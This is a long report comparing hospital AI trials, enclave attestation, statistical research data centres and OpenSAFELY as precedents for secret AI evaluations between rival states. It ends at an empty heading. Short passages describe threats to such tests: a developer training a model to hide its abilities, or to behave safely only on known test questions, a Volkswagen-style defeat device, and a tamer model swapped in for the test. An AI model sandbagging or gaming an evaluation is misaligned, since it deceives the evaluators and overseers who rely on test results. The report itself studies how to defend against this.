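# Data Clean Rooms and Enclave-Based Algorithm Validation as Precedents for AI Evaluation Between States

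## The problem of testing a secret algorithm on protected data

Many useful analyses need one organisation's program and another's data, and often neither organisation will hand its part over. Hospitals test commercial diagnostic software on patient records, advertisers match their customer lists against those of media companies, and statistical offices let outside researchers work on confidential files. Each field has its own mix of contracts, supervised facilities and computer systems for this work. Some use data clean rooms, which are cloud services that analyse several parties' data together under rules on queries and exports. AI testing has the same problem, because developers keep their models secret and testers keep their questions secret. The problem is harder when developer and tester answer to rival governments, and the arrangements that hospitals, banks and companies already use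 are the nearest thing to a precedent.

Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust, a large public hospital group in London, is an ordinary example. It was considering software from Aidoc, a Tel Aviv company, that looks for blood clots in the lungs on chest scans ordered for other reasons. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The hospital anonymised the CT scans of 5,042 patients and sent them to Aidoc's algorithm, which analysed them in the cloud and returned a positive or negative label for each. Radiologists confirmed 81 of the 93 positives, including 11 that the doctors who wrote the original reports had missed.

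In this trial the hospital was the data holder, the party whose protected data an analysis uses. Aidoc was the algorithm owner, the party whose secret code runs on the data. The hospital carried the risk because its data moved. It had a signed data processing agreement, and the cloud providers held a recognised security certificate, but no agreement could have made the scans secret again if someone had copied them. In *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) write that a hospital sharing patient data risks liability for theft or misuse, trouble with data-protection law, and public anger. They add that the hospital may bear more of the risk than the developer and receive much less of the money.

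MedPerf, the platform built by Karargyris and colleagues, instead sends the trained model to each hospital, which runs it locally and reports only performance figures. One competition tested 41 models at 32 sites this way. Patients' records stay at the hospital, but Karargyris and colleagues concede that sending models out may create a different type of risk, since a site that holds the model could copy it. Testing each algorithm only where its owner already has data would avoid exposing either the records or the model, but the results would be a poor guide to how the algorithm performs elsewhere. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that one model in the brain-tumour work on MedPerf reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another.

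### The same problem in AI evaluation

An evaluation of an AI model has the same structure. The developer is the algorithm owner, and its asset is the model weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The evaluator is the data holder, and its asset is a set of secret test questions. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), until recently either the evaluator gave up its prompts or the developer gave up its weights.

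Leaked test questions do a different kind of harm from leaked weights. If the questions end up in a later model's training data, that model's score measures memory, and the evaluator must write a new test. A developer that knows the questions could also exploit them on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) mentions training a model to hide its abilities on particular tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks. Some questions are dangerous in themselves, such as those that probe knowledge of cyberattacks.

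Evaluators usually send their questions through an API, an interface to a model that stays on the developer's own servers. This favours the developer, which keeps its model private and can record the questions. Some developers promise to keep no logs, but an outsider has no obvious way to check. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore made a separate "semi-private" set of questions for commercial models and kept their fully private set away from them. Giving the evaluator the model's weights would keep the questions secret, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading developer's weights unencrypted to protect a test.

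Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) define the problem in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Let P<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model owner wants to keep private and R<sub>M</sub> the information that it requires from the evaluator, and let P<sub>E</sub> and R<sub>E</sub> be the same two sets for the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if either P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> or P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> is non-empty, and a mutual privacy problem exists if both are. P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> is non-empty because evaluators can test more thoroughly if they see a model's internals, its training data, or a version without safeguards. The case for P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> is less obvious, since a developer has no legitimate need to read the test questions. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the developer still needs assurance that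 the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and guarding what it learns, and that the obvious way to get this assurance is to watch the evaluator.

The Volkswagen emissions case illustrates the risk of letting a company learn how it will be tested. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and similar signs. The company could hardly have written that software without detailed knowledge of the procedure. An AI developer would not even need to detect the test, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

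There are reasonable objections to letting evaluators keep their tests secret. The public may want to scrutinise the tests, and a secret test could be a bad one. To address this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an outside body could accredit evaluators. Developers also know their models best, and Anthropic wrote after one outside audit that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. The reply is that broader access would give evaluators most of the same benefit, though they would have to rediscover some of what the developer already knows. This seems right when the evaluator suspects the developer of gaming the test, but less clearly right when the two trust each other and the evaluator is exploring the model rather than scoring it.

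Bucknall and colleagues see several possible solutions. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets, if the two sides could agree on who it should be. Cryptographic proofs might someday work, though the research they found protects only the model owner. The remaining option, special hardware, was at an early stage when they wrote, and the demonstration they cite revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. That option has since advanced quickly, and in August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a Gemini model had been tested this way on outside evaluators' secret prompts.

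### How an enclave works

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a computer whose memory is meant to be unreadable even to the machine's operator. On an ordinary rented computer, the operator's control software can read everything the customer's program does. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how the chip maker AMD prevents this. When an enclave starts, a security processor on the chip generates a new encryption key, which lasts only until the enclave stops. Circuits on the chip encrypt whatever the enclave writes to memory. The operator can still schedule the program or switch it off, but sees only encrypted data if it reads the enclave's memory.

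Encryption alone would not tell a distant party which program is running behind it, so the chip also measures the program. As it loads the code it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. AMD's design builds this up one block of memory at a time:

D<sub>n+1</sub> = H(D<sub>n</sub>, H(contents of the block), address, type, permissions)

Here H is the hash function and D<sub>n</sub> is the fingerprint so far. Each step includes the previous one, so changing a single byte, or the order or address of the code, changes the final value, called the measurement.

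The next step is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the code an enclave is running. The chip signs the measurement of that code with a key derived from secrets fixed in the silicon during manufacture, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip. The enclave can add a little data to the statement, normally a random number that the remote party has just chosen and the fingerprint of a new public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave. The random number prevents the replay of an old statement, and the public key gives the remote party a channel that ends inside this particular enclave.

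Each party then compares the measurement with the value it expects. In the standard model of the Internet Engineering Task Force, as *TrustMee* (2026) describes it, an attester supplies evidence, a verifier appraises it against reference values, and a relying party acts on the appraisal. In an AI test, the developer and the evaluator are both relying parties, and Trask and colleagues have each of them verify the evidence itself. The expected value comes from a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets a bit-for-bit identical program and therefore the same measurement.

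Each party hands over the decryption key to its secrets only after the attestation matches the approved code, a step engineers call key release. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which the developer encrypts its model, then encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key so that only the enclave can open it. The evaluator does the same with its test code and questions. The encrypted files can pass through anyone's computers. The test runs inside the enclave and produces a single overall result, and the chip signs another statement that ties this result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. The score can then go over an encrypted channel to whichever party the two have agreed on.

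How much an enclave adds to the price and delay of running a model depends mostly on the type of chip. Schnabl and colleagues used enclaves that had no access to graphics processors. Running a small Llama model without a graphics processor raised the price about 22-fold, and the enclave then roughly doubled it. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré ran models on an Nvidia graphics processor with enclave features and measured under 1% extra delay for a model of 32 billion parameters with long inputs. Small models slowed down more, by about 28% for one of 3 billion parameters.

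### What attestation leaves open

A valid attestation shows which code ran. Asad and colleagues describe the measurement as "identity, not behavior." The chip will measure and sign a program that contains a back door just as it would any other. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) concludes that a measurement therefore indicates known-good code only if it can be traced to audited source code.

An enclave protects a customer from the cloud provider, but Trask and colleagues point out that it doesn't protect two customers from each other unless both have examined the program that will handle their secrets. Their simple example is an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their balances. They read a short public program, check that an enclave is running it, and each send in a number. An AI test is harder because the developer's code for running the model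 and the evaluator's code for grading it may themselves be trade secrets. *Attestable Audit* (2026) notes that nobody can work out the expected measurement of a program they are not allowed to see. It proposes running automated checks on the hidden source code inside an enclave and attesting to the findings. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out parts of its code, provided that those parts call only functions from an approved list that cannot send data out. With either method, the other party learns less than it would by reading the code.

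Attestation also doesn't show whether the output is harmless. Even though the millionaires' program is honest and correct, one of them could run it repeatedly with invented balances. Each answer can halve the possible range of the other's fortune, so twenty runs can find a balance of up to a million dollars to the nearest dollar. Similarly, a test that returned a score for every question over many runs could reveal a lot about the questions or the model. The protection has to come from limits on what the program outputs and how often.

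Another gap is that AMD's measurement covers only what the chip loads at launch, while model weights and test questions usually arrive afterwards. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a remedy for AI agents, in which the program includes a fingerprint of its input and output in the signed statement. An evaluator can then prove that a score belongs to a file with a certain fingerprint, but not that the file is the model the developer sells to the public rather than a tamer version prepared for the test. Schnabl and colleagues would close this gap by also running the public service in an enclave, so that each user could check that its model has the same fingerprint as the tested one. Fingerprints would not let Aidoc check whether a hospital's scans were genuine.

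### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review have now replaced computing cost as the main bottleneck in secure tests of this kind. That fits the gaps above, most of which hardware cannot fill. Any joint analysis, with or without an enclave, has to settle who approves the code, what may leave, who runs the machine, and who pays if someone breaks the rules.

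Code approval is the check that analysis code must pass before it may access protected data. The data holder can do it, as can a reviewer whom both sides accept or, indirectly, a regulator. Aidoc's product already had European and American regulatory approval when the London hospital tried it, but such approval addresses whether a device is fit for medical use, not what its code does with a scan after reading it.

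Output rules govern which results may leave the protected environment, in what form and how often. Aidoc's algorithm returned one label per scan to the hospital, which already held the scans, so there was little to restrict. The same list would disclose medical information about 5,042 people if it went to an outside party.

The host is whoever operates the computer or cloud account on which the joint analysis runs. Enclaves reduce the host's power but do not remove it. The host can still stop the work at any moment. Asad and colleagues assume that the cloud company may misuse its control software, but trust it not to attack the chip physically. Biderman and colleagues admit that their demonstration required trusting Microsoft's Azure cloud, because part of the software on the machine was closed-source.

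Liability is a legal matter. The London hospital had an agreement that bound Aidoc to its instructions, and it could enforce that agreement in court. Contracts can also cover leaks that engineers cannot prevent. For example, evaluators get more precise results if they see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, but an attacker can use those numbers to infer details of the model's design. Bucknall and colleagues think a thorough legal agreement could make that risk acceptable.

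Between states, that last answer is the weakest. Rival governments share no court that could enforce an order for one to compensate the other, and money would be a poor remedy for the loss of weights with military uses or test questions that draw on classified knowledge. The technical assumptions are weaker too. Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude against the user. That is reasonable for a company whose adversary is a competitor, but an intelligence service can put legal pressure on firms in its own country and has the laboratories for the physical attacks that Asad and colleagues leave outside their model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several vendors' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to believe, but they acknowledge that this weakens secrecy, since one broken enclave is enough to leak the model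 and the questions.

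## Research data centres: the Five Safes and human output checking

Statistical offices hold tax, census and business data that researchers want to analyse at the level of individual records. Many offices run research data centres, which are controlled physical or remote facilities where approved researchers work on the confidential files and take away only results that have passed a review. Health services run similar facilities under names such as trusted research environment or secure data environment. The office is usually both data holder and host, and the researcher's code is rarely a secret, so a research data centre protects only one side's secrets, whereas an AI developer and an evaluator both have secrets to protect. Research data centres are still a useful precedent because their staff have long experience in deciding which results may leave.

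In Britain, the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 governed access to the business records of the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The act provided only for published totals, so letting a researcher see individual records took extensive legal negotiation. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, recount that the ONS board received a proposal for a "virtual" research data centre at the start of 2003. Felix Ritchie, who worked at ONS, devised an accompanying framework of safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe outputs. The framework included safe data by 2008, and a New Zealand researcher named it the Five Safes in the early 2010s. In *Secure access to confidential microdata* (Ritchie, 2008), the centre's founder writes that it grew from almost nothing to a major resource for British academics in four years.

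A 2007 act then created the legal status of "approved researcher", and the Digital Economy Act 2017 set up accreditation for projects, people, settings and outputs, run by the UK Statistics Authority. Other countries built centres too. In *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, Alves and Ritchie credit this spread to software that shows a researcher the screen of a distant computer while the files stay where they are. By their count, most European countries had at least one centre, as did the United States, Canada, Mexico, South Africa, Japan, Australia and New Zealand.

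### Five questions that offset one another

Each of the Five Safes is a question with its own typical control. Safe projects concerns whether the proposed use of the data is appropriate, and reviewers usually judge a written application on purpose, lawfulness and public benefit. Safe people concerns how far the data holder can trust the users, which most centres address through training. Safe settings concerns how well the building or computer system protects the data. A typical centre blocks the internet and stops users from copying files in or out. Safe data concerns whether the records contain more detail than the project needs, and the holder at the very least removes names. Safe outputs concerns whether the results could reveal something about a person or a firm, and staff review them for this.

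A data holder can accept a weak answer to one question if the answers to the others are strong. Green and Ritchie illustrate this with three ways of sharing the same dataset.

| Way of sharing | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | No control | No control | No control | No control | Full anonymisation |
| Licensed download | Online application | Licence terms | Online guidance | No control | Little detail, for example on location |
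| Research data centre | Application with human review | Compulsory training | Isolated environment | Staff review every output | Only names and similar identifiers removed |

Someone who publishes a file on the internet cannot control who uses it or why, so all the protection has to come from removing detail from the data. A research data centre can leave the records almost intact because it controls everything else. The same reasoning applies to smaller design choices. When other statisticians warned that regression results from remote systems could leak information and proposed limits on outputs, Ritchie argued that the researchers were the real risk and that controlling them better might be more effective.

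Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, think this balancing is an illusion. Their example is a poorly vetted user. A better setting will not make up for the poor vetting, because a remote user can record the screen and extract the data automatically, and even in a locked room a user can memorise a few facts. A stricter project review will not help much either, since the user writes the project description. Culnane and colleagues compare the Five Safes to a house of cards, in which the failure of one can bring down the rest, whereas supporters compare them to the sliders on an audio equaliser.

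They also complain that nothing in the framework favours strong technical measures such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one person's record can change a result by much. An organisation can adopt the Five Safes and declare its data safe with no real protection against re-identification. It can also never revisit that judgement, although people's motives change and new datasets appear that an attacker could match against the old one.

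Green and Ritchie answer that these critics have mistaken "safe" for an absolute standard, when each of the five is a scale. They accept that an organisation can use the framework badly, but blame the organisation. They also defend the lack of measurement, arguing that any figure for disclosure risk depends on guesses about the attacker's motives, knowledge and time, and that nobody can model the chance that an authorised user will sell what he sees. Ritchie is defending a framework he invented, but the point about spurious precision is fair.

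The two sides are closer than they sound, because Green and Ritchie also hold that the five dimensions depend on each other. A computer control works better with a trained user, and training works better with a well-designed computer system. Green and Ritchie conclude that a designer must judge all five together, while Culnane and colleagues conclude that a bad user undoes the other four. Green and Ritchie's more optimistic reading seems reasonable for academics with careers to lose. It is much less reasonable for evaluators who work for a rival state, because they may have the motive, the skill and the official backing to get round the other controls. A developer would have to assume no control in the "people" column, and the table allows this only in the row where everything sensitive has been removed from the data.

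### Accreditation and penalties

In Britain, anyone who wants to use the centres of ONS, the tax authority and several other bodies must take a course called Safe Researcher Training. *Teaching researchers about data protection law* (Green, Ritchie and Tilbrook) describes it as the only accredited course for researchers so far under the 2017 act. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a review for Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that practice elsewhere varies a good deal. Canada runs stringent background checks and requires a lifelong pledge of secrecy. The European Central Bank requires a pledge but no checks or training. Eurostat accredits the researcher's university, then assesses the project rather than the person. Accreditation lasts five years in Britain and until it is blocked in Hungary.

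Green and colleagues note that a researcher who produces a disclosive output can go to jail. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime, with narrow exceptions, even to try to re-identify people in anonymised data. Most offices accept responsibility for an output that their staff have checked, but the European Central Bank checks no outputs, and researchers there accept permanent responsibility for any bad outcome, including accidents.

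Culnane and colleagues argue that the chance of being caught matters more than the user's character, and that much misuse is curiosity about a neighbour or a former partner. Regular audits deter such users, but they would deter a government employee acting on orders far less, because his employer would support him and the court that could jail him is in another country. Eurostat's practice of accrediting institutions looks more useful between states because a government can at least lose its access, though that does not undo a leak.

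### One result from request to release

A researcher who wants to use a table she has produced inside the centre in a paper moves it to an outputs folder and fills in a request form. HBS (2026), the service that gives researchers access to health records in Northern Ireland, sets out how to prepare the request. If the checker needs a table of counts to see that the result is safe, but the researcher does not need to publish those counts, she leaves them in a separate file and gives its name and location on the form. She also compares the tables in her request, in case small numbers can be worked out from the differences between them. Any graph must be a flat image with no data embedded in the file.

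The checker first looks at the type of statistic. Some types, such as most linear regression coefficients, are safe because of their mathematical form and need only a quick look. Others, such as averages and counts, can expose someone, so the researcher or the checker must show that the particular result does not. The checker looks at how many people or firms each number is based on, whether one of them dominates it, and whether the researcher has left out a category. Two expert staff typically check each output, according to DARE UK's page on *SACRO*, a British project to automate part of this work.

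The slides in DARE UK's *SACRO* (2024) show that checkers can release an output, release part of it, or refuse it. If they hold anything back, they explain why, and the researcher adjusts the table or reworks the analysis and applies again. Once the checkers approve an output, the file leaves the centre and nobody can recall it.

Some centres keep the checker closer to the project. On ERICA, a cloud platform for research on sensitive data, the user first attests that she has protected the results, and a "project controller" then approves the export. *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* says that the project's own chief investigator normally appoints this controller, although a data custodian sometimes chooses the controller instead. To offset this, ERICA logs every approval and archives a full copy of every file that crosses the boundary. Such an archive would help two states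 that later disagreed about what had left a test, as long as both could read it and neither could alter it.

### The minimum count and the dominance rule

The table below uses invented figures for the turnover of three industries in one town, in millions of euros. The researcher wants to publish the first three columns. The other columns are for the checker.

| Industry | Firms | Turnover | Largest firm | Second largest | All others |
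|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakeries | 12 | 24 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| Boatbuilding | 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Machine tools | 8 | 100 | 80 | 14 | 6 |

The minimum count is the simplest test. A guide for output checkers, *Quantitative Data*, gives the example of requiring at least five observations behind any frequency. Boatbuilding fails because it has only three firms. The two smaller firms could together subtract their turnovers from the total and learn the largest firm's exact turnover.

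Machine tools passes with eight firms, but one firm accounts for most of the figure. The dominance rule catches this. One common version, the p% rule, orders the firms by size and requires that

x<sub>3</sub> + x<sub>4</sub> + … + x<sub>N</sub> ≥ (p/100) · x<sub>1</sub>

where x<sub>1</sub> is the largest firm's value. With p set at 10, the firms from the third largest down must add up to at least 10% of the largest. In machine tools they add up to 6, and 10% of 80 is 8, so the cell fails. The second-largest firm could subtract its own 14 from the published 100 and estimate its rival's turnover at 86, which is only 7.5% too high. For bakeries the smaller firms add up to 17 against a requirement of 0.4.

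Another version, the N,K rule, requires the largest N contributors to make up less than K% of the total. With N at 2 and K at 90, machine tools fails again because its two largest firms have 94% of the turnover, while bakeries passes with 29%.

The researcher could withhold both failing figures or merge the two industries into one row with 11 firms and a turnover of 109. In the merged row, the firms below the top two have a combined turnover of 15, which is more than 8, and the top two account for about 86%, so the row passes every test. Merging loses some detail but leaves the paper with a usable figure.

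Green and colleagues write that detecting the dominance problem requires knowledge of the individual values, which a reader of the published columns does not have, and that researchers often ignore the rule although it is easy to calculate. Other risks are harder to check by calculation. If a study finds that every student in a survey has tried cannabis, the figure exposes each of them, however many there were. An office could ban results of 0% or 100%, but this would also block harmless ones, such as the finding that no 16-year-old has a degree. A researcher could also get round the ban by reporting that 37% of a group left school with no qualifications and 63% with school qualifications only, which implies that nobody had a higher qualification.

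The minimum count rule could apply directly to an AI test. A score for a single secret question is a cell with a count of one, and requiring every published score to cover, say, fifty questions would hide the individual answers. The dominance rule would matter if some questions carried much more weight than others. Neither rule covers the row labels, and in a test of military capabilities the developer may learn what the evaluator is worried about from a category's name alone.

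### Fixed rules or rules of thumb

Offices differ in how strictly they apply these tests. In rules-based checking, an office never releases an output that breaks a rule, and someone has to write a new rule for any case the existing rules don't cover. This works well for official statistics, where the same tables appear every year, but badly for research. Researchers transform variables and choose unusual subgroups, so a limit strict enough for every case will block many harmless results.

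In principles-based checking, the same limits are rules of thumb. A researcher can ask for an exception if she does so rarely and can show that the output is not disclosive and matters to her work. Otherwise the checker applies the limit as a hard rule. Green and colleagues think this is extremely efficient because staff spend time only on worthwhile exceptions, but it depends on researchers understanding the system and cooperating. In a 2016 survey of research data centres, the two approaches were about equally common. By 2020 most European centres claimed to be principles-based, with France the main exception.

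Alves and Ritchie sort requests into four groups with names from management research. Runners are most of the requests, and simple rules can settle them. Repeaters need some human interpretation, strangers are rare and need a statistician, and aliens are requests that should never be granted, such as one for a copy of the raw records. A rules-based office can automate the runners and write new rules to cover some strangers. A principles-based office has to keep people available for the rest.

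Fixed rules would probably suit states better than principles-based checking, although Alves and Ritchie report that many statisticians regard the latter as the gold standard. Principles-based checking allows exceptions, which need a judge both sides trust, and an evaluator from a rival state would have an obvious interest in asking for more of them. Rules agreed by both governments in advance would lose some useful results but leave less to argue about during the test.

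### Cost, delay and error

Most of the evidence on how well human checking works comes from the people who run it. It is fairly clear on staff time. France allows a project 20 outputs at an average of 30 minutes each before it charges, and the Netherlands charges nothing for an output that staff can check in under half an hour. Waiting times are much longer. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, the project's 2023 final report by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, puts them at over ten days in some of the busier British centres, and longer for machine-learning results. If the half-hour yardsticks are a fair guide to the work involved, most of the delay must be queueing.

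Green and colleagues list Australia, France, Germany, Portugal and the UK among the countries that check every output. Other offices reduce the work by checking less. Denmark checked every output from inexperienced researchers and a random sample from the rest. Sweden, Belgium and the European Central Bank checked none and trusted researchers to follow the guidance.

Two checkers can reach different decisions on the same table. *Output checking*, a set of slides hosted by Statistics Denmark, lists consistency between checkers as a practical problem, along with cost and time limits. Differences between centres are easier to document. *The challenges of replication* (2025), which describes an attempt to repeat a study of health records in two English environments, recommends that centres define which outputs they permit, how they assess them and how a researcher can appeal.

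ADRN, a British network for research on administrative records, reports many years of releasing outputs "with very few problems" and calls the remaining risk negligible. This is credible because research results usually come from samples and transformed variables, and good statistics tend to avoid tiny groups. But ADRN was judging its own system, and its record leaves out any disclosure that nobody noticed. An intelligence service that had learned something from a released table would not report it, so the low error rate is weaker evidence where the person receiving the output is the adversary.

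### SACRO and semi-automated checking

The SACRO project aimed to shorten the queue by having software do the routine part of the work. It was funded by DARE UK, a national programme for research on sensitive data. Its main tool is a package called acro, which runs while the researcher is still analysing the data. In Python, for example, she types `acro.crosstab()` instead of the usual `pd.crosstab()`. She gets the usual table, plus a warning about any cell that breaks the limits the centre's staff have set in a text file. The package can blank those cells and recalculate the totals, or she can keep them and attach a request for an exception.

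Another program shows the checker the results, with problem cells highlighted and a recommendation. The checker can overrule the recommendation but has to record why. This keeps a person in charge, while the software checks for dominance, a step people tend to skip. The first check also happens earlier, while the researcher's analysis is still easy to change.

A centre in the Grampian region of Scotland tested SACRO on old projects, compared the results with its human checkers' decisions, and reported that the software was as accurate as a human checker. This is encouraging, but the centre was part of the project, and Smith and colleagues give no counts of outputs, misses or false alarms. The centre also found that the package covered too few of the methods that R users rely on. The software still could not detect when a new table could reveal confidential information if compared with an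 older one.

Smith and colleagues expected most British centres to have the software available by the end of 2025. Eurostat had by then built an early version into its remote-access system. It is less clear how many British centres had the software by that date. DARE UK's *Semi-automated Checking of Research Outputs and Support for AI (SACRO)* page, which covers the current tools, still calls human checking costly and time-consuming. *FAIR by design (TRACE)* (2026) describes a newer environment that relies on the data owner to review every output by hand and does not yet have a more integrated process.

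### Releasing a trained model

Researchers increasingly want to export trained machine-learning models instead of tables. The minimum count can't be applied to a model, because it may have millions of weights and no weight is based on a particular number of people. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) gives other reasons that models defeat the established checks, including their size, the chance that they contain pieces of their training data, and the lack of any agreed level of acceptable risk. It also cites interviews at twenty research environments, which found no guidelines, mature processes or tools for checking models. DARE UK (2023) likewise reported that centres lacked the staff and skills to check them. An AI evaluation would face the same difficulty if it returned a fine-tuned model or long transcripts, but not if it returned only a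 few scores.

The main test is an attack called membership inference, in which the tester guesses from the model's behaviour on a record whether that record was in the training data. If the guesses are better than chance, the model is leaking information about individuals. GRAIMATTER, the project that preceded SACRO, recommended that the centre's own staff run such attacks before release. For this they need a random part of the data that the research team never sees, so that they can compare the model's behaviour on its training records with its behaviour on similar records it was not trained on. The SACRO tools run these attacks and can also flag risky settings before training begins.

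The tools work best on models made of decision trees, which are commonly used for tables of records. Smith and colleagues found that they could predict with high accuracy when such a model was unnecessarily risky, and that this risk was largely unrelated to how well the model performed. A researcher can therefore often choose a safer version without losing much performance. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) builds on this kind of testing. It also notes that refusing to release models harms science, since nobody else can then reproduce the results, and that the British regulator offers general advice but no practical tools.

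A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. Brännvall and colleagues describe a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Among 1,000 training records it will flag about one by chance, and a few more flags would not stand out, so the model could expose several people without the tester noticing. Averaging the results makes such leaks even harder to notice, because the risk often falls on a few unusual people. Brännvall and colleagues want centres to validate each test beforehand on models whose leakage is known, as laboratories do with medical tests, and to report how much leakage the test could have missed.

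European regulators have so far left this open. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on anonymisation that cover AI models. Under the draft, a re-identification technique counts as successful even if it works against only one person. The board expects organisations to document their testing but does not explain how to design a test or what its result proves. The EU law on the European Health Data Space requires the bodies that grant access to health records to review every download so that only non-personal data leaves. Findata, the Finnish authority for reuse of health data, already sends applicants a questionnaire about how they built the model and what they will use it for, with attack testing as one of many questions.

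A centre can also keep the model and let outsiders send it queries. It can then withdraw access when attackers improve, which it can't do once it has released the weights. Some attacks still work when the service returns only a label for each query, and an attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening many accounts. Anthropic has described campaigns to copy its models' abilities that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. Training with differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds against any attack, including ones not yet invented, but makes the model less accurate.

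*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes that centres holding the most hazardous biological data never release the weights of models trained on it. The centres' output checkers would look for dangerous genetic sequences and laboratory instructions as well as personal information, so they would need training in both biology and statistics.

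## OpenSAFELY: approving code before it runs on patient records

OpenSAFELY is a platform that lets researchers analyse the patient records of general practitioners (GPs) in England without seeing them. Researchers write a program, it runs in the data centre that already stores the records, and they get back summary tables and graphs. In most research data centres, by contrast, approved researchers look at confidential records while they work, and staff check what they take away. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford builds the software. NHS England, the national body that oversees the health service, is the data controller, which makes it legally responsible for the use of the data.

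The Oxford team developed the platform in response to COVID-19. Earlier attempts to gather GP records in a central database had caused so much concern that 3 million people opted out of research, according to the Bennett Institute (2025). The team also had little faith in pseudonymisation, which means removing names, addresses and other explicit identifiers. According to OpenSAFELY's technical summary, a dishonest user could, for example, find a celebrity's entire medical history by searching for facts that are already public. An AI evaluator has a harder version of this problem, because nothing it could remove from a secret test question would make the question safe to show.

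### From application to published result

A new user must first complete the Safe Researcher Training that other British centres require. The Bennett Institute's *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) explains that she must also sign a data access agreement and show that she can work with health records and version-control tools. The institute then checks that her project application is complete and feasible, two advisory groups comment on it, and NHS England decides whether to approve it.

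One of these groups consists of GPs from the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners. According to NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026) minutes for August, they assessed four projects, considering whether each fitted the government's legal direction, which permitted purpose it served, and how it would help patients and staff. On a London borough's study of end-of-life care, they warned that GPs are no longer paid for keeping a palliative care register, so a missing entry does not prove that a patient went without care. Someone reading the study's code would be unlikely to spot that problem. The group's feedback form, however, has no question about code.

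The researcher writes her program against mock data, which the platform calls dummy data. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *OpenSAFELY*. She begins with a query in ehrQL, a language the team designed for health records, that defines the patients and variables she needs. For a study of high blood pressure, the variables might be age, sex, latest reading and date of first prescription. The software invents a table of random patients with those columns, and she writes the rest of the analysis on her own computer in Python, R or Stata. Because the software creates the mock data independently of the real records, the code cannot disclose anything about a patient and she can publish it freely. But the invented columns have no realistic relationship to one another. She cannot use them to tell whether a drug seems to work or whether England has enough suitable patients for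 the study, and she may find errors harder to trace.

She stores the code on GitHub, a website for sharing and tracking software. Each time she uploads a new version, automatic tests run the whole program on mock data and report any crash. When the program works, she logs in to the platform's jobs site and chooses which steps to run on real records. According to OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site* page, the server then creates an empty temporary folder, copies in the code, runs it, keeps the files whose names match the outputs she declared in advance, and deletes the folder. The program uses prebuilt software packages with fixed versions, so it behaves as it did in testing.

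The researcher must label each output file as highly or moderately sensitive. She can view only the moderately sensitive files, using a tool called Airlock through a remote desktop on the secure server. These files must contain summary data. The server withholds a file that has a column of patient identifiers or is too large, and refuses unsupported file types. OpenSAFELY's *Platform news* (2024) also describes a default in the ehrQL tool for calculating rates, which replaces any count of seven or less with zero and then rounds to the nearest five. A rate of 6 patients in 52 becomes 0 in 50, and 13 in 52 becomes 15 in 50. The researcher can switch this off if a later step of her analysis needs exact figures.

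To take a result out of OpenSAFELY, a researcher submits a request describing each file, and two trained checkers review it, much as in other research data centres. The Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* (2023) gives results for individual GP practices as an example of what checkers reject. The researcher can share approved files with close collaborators, but NHS England must agree before she publishes them.

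| Step | What people see | What software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Application | NHS England and its advisers read the purpose, benefits and ethics approval | Nothing |
| Writing code | The researcher sees mock data, and colleagues can read her code | Whether the program runs to the end on mock data |
| Running code | The public sees who ran which project and when | Whether the user has permission and the code is on GitHub |
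| First look at results | The researcher sees summary files and error logs on the secure server | File type, file size and patient-identifier columns |
| Release | Two checkers see the files and her description of them | Nothing further |
| Publication | NHS England sees the results, then everyone sees the results and the code | Nothing further |

### Who reads the code

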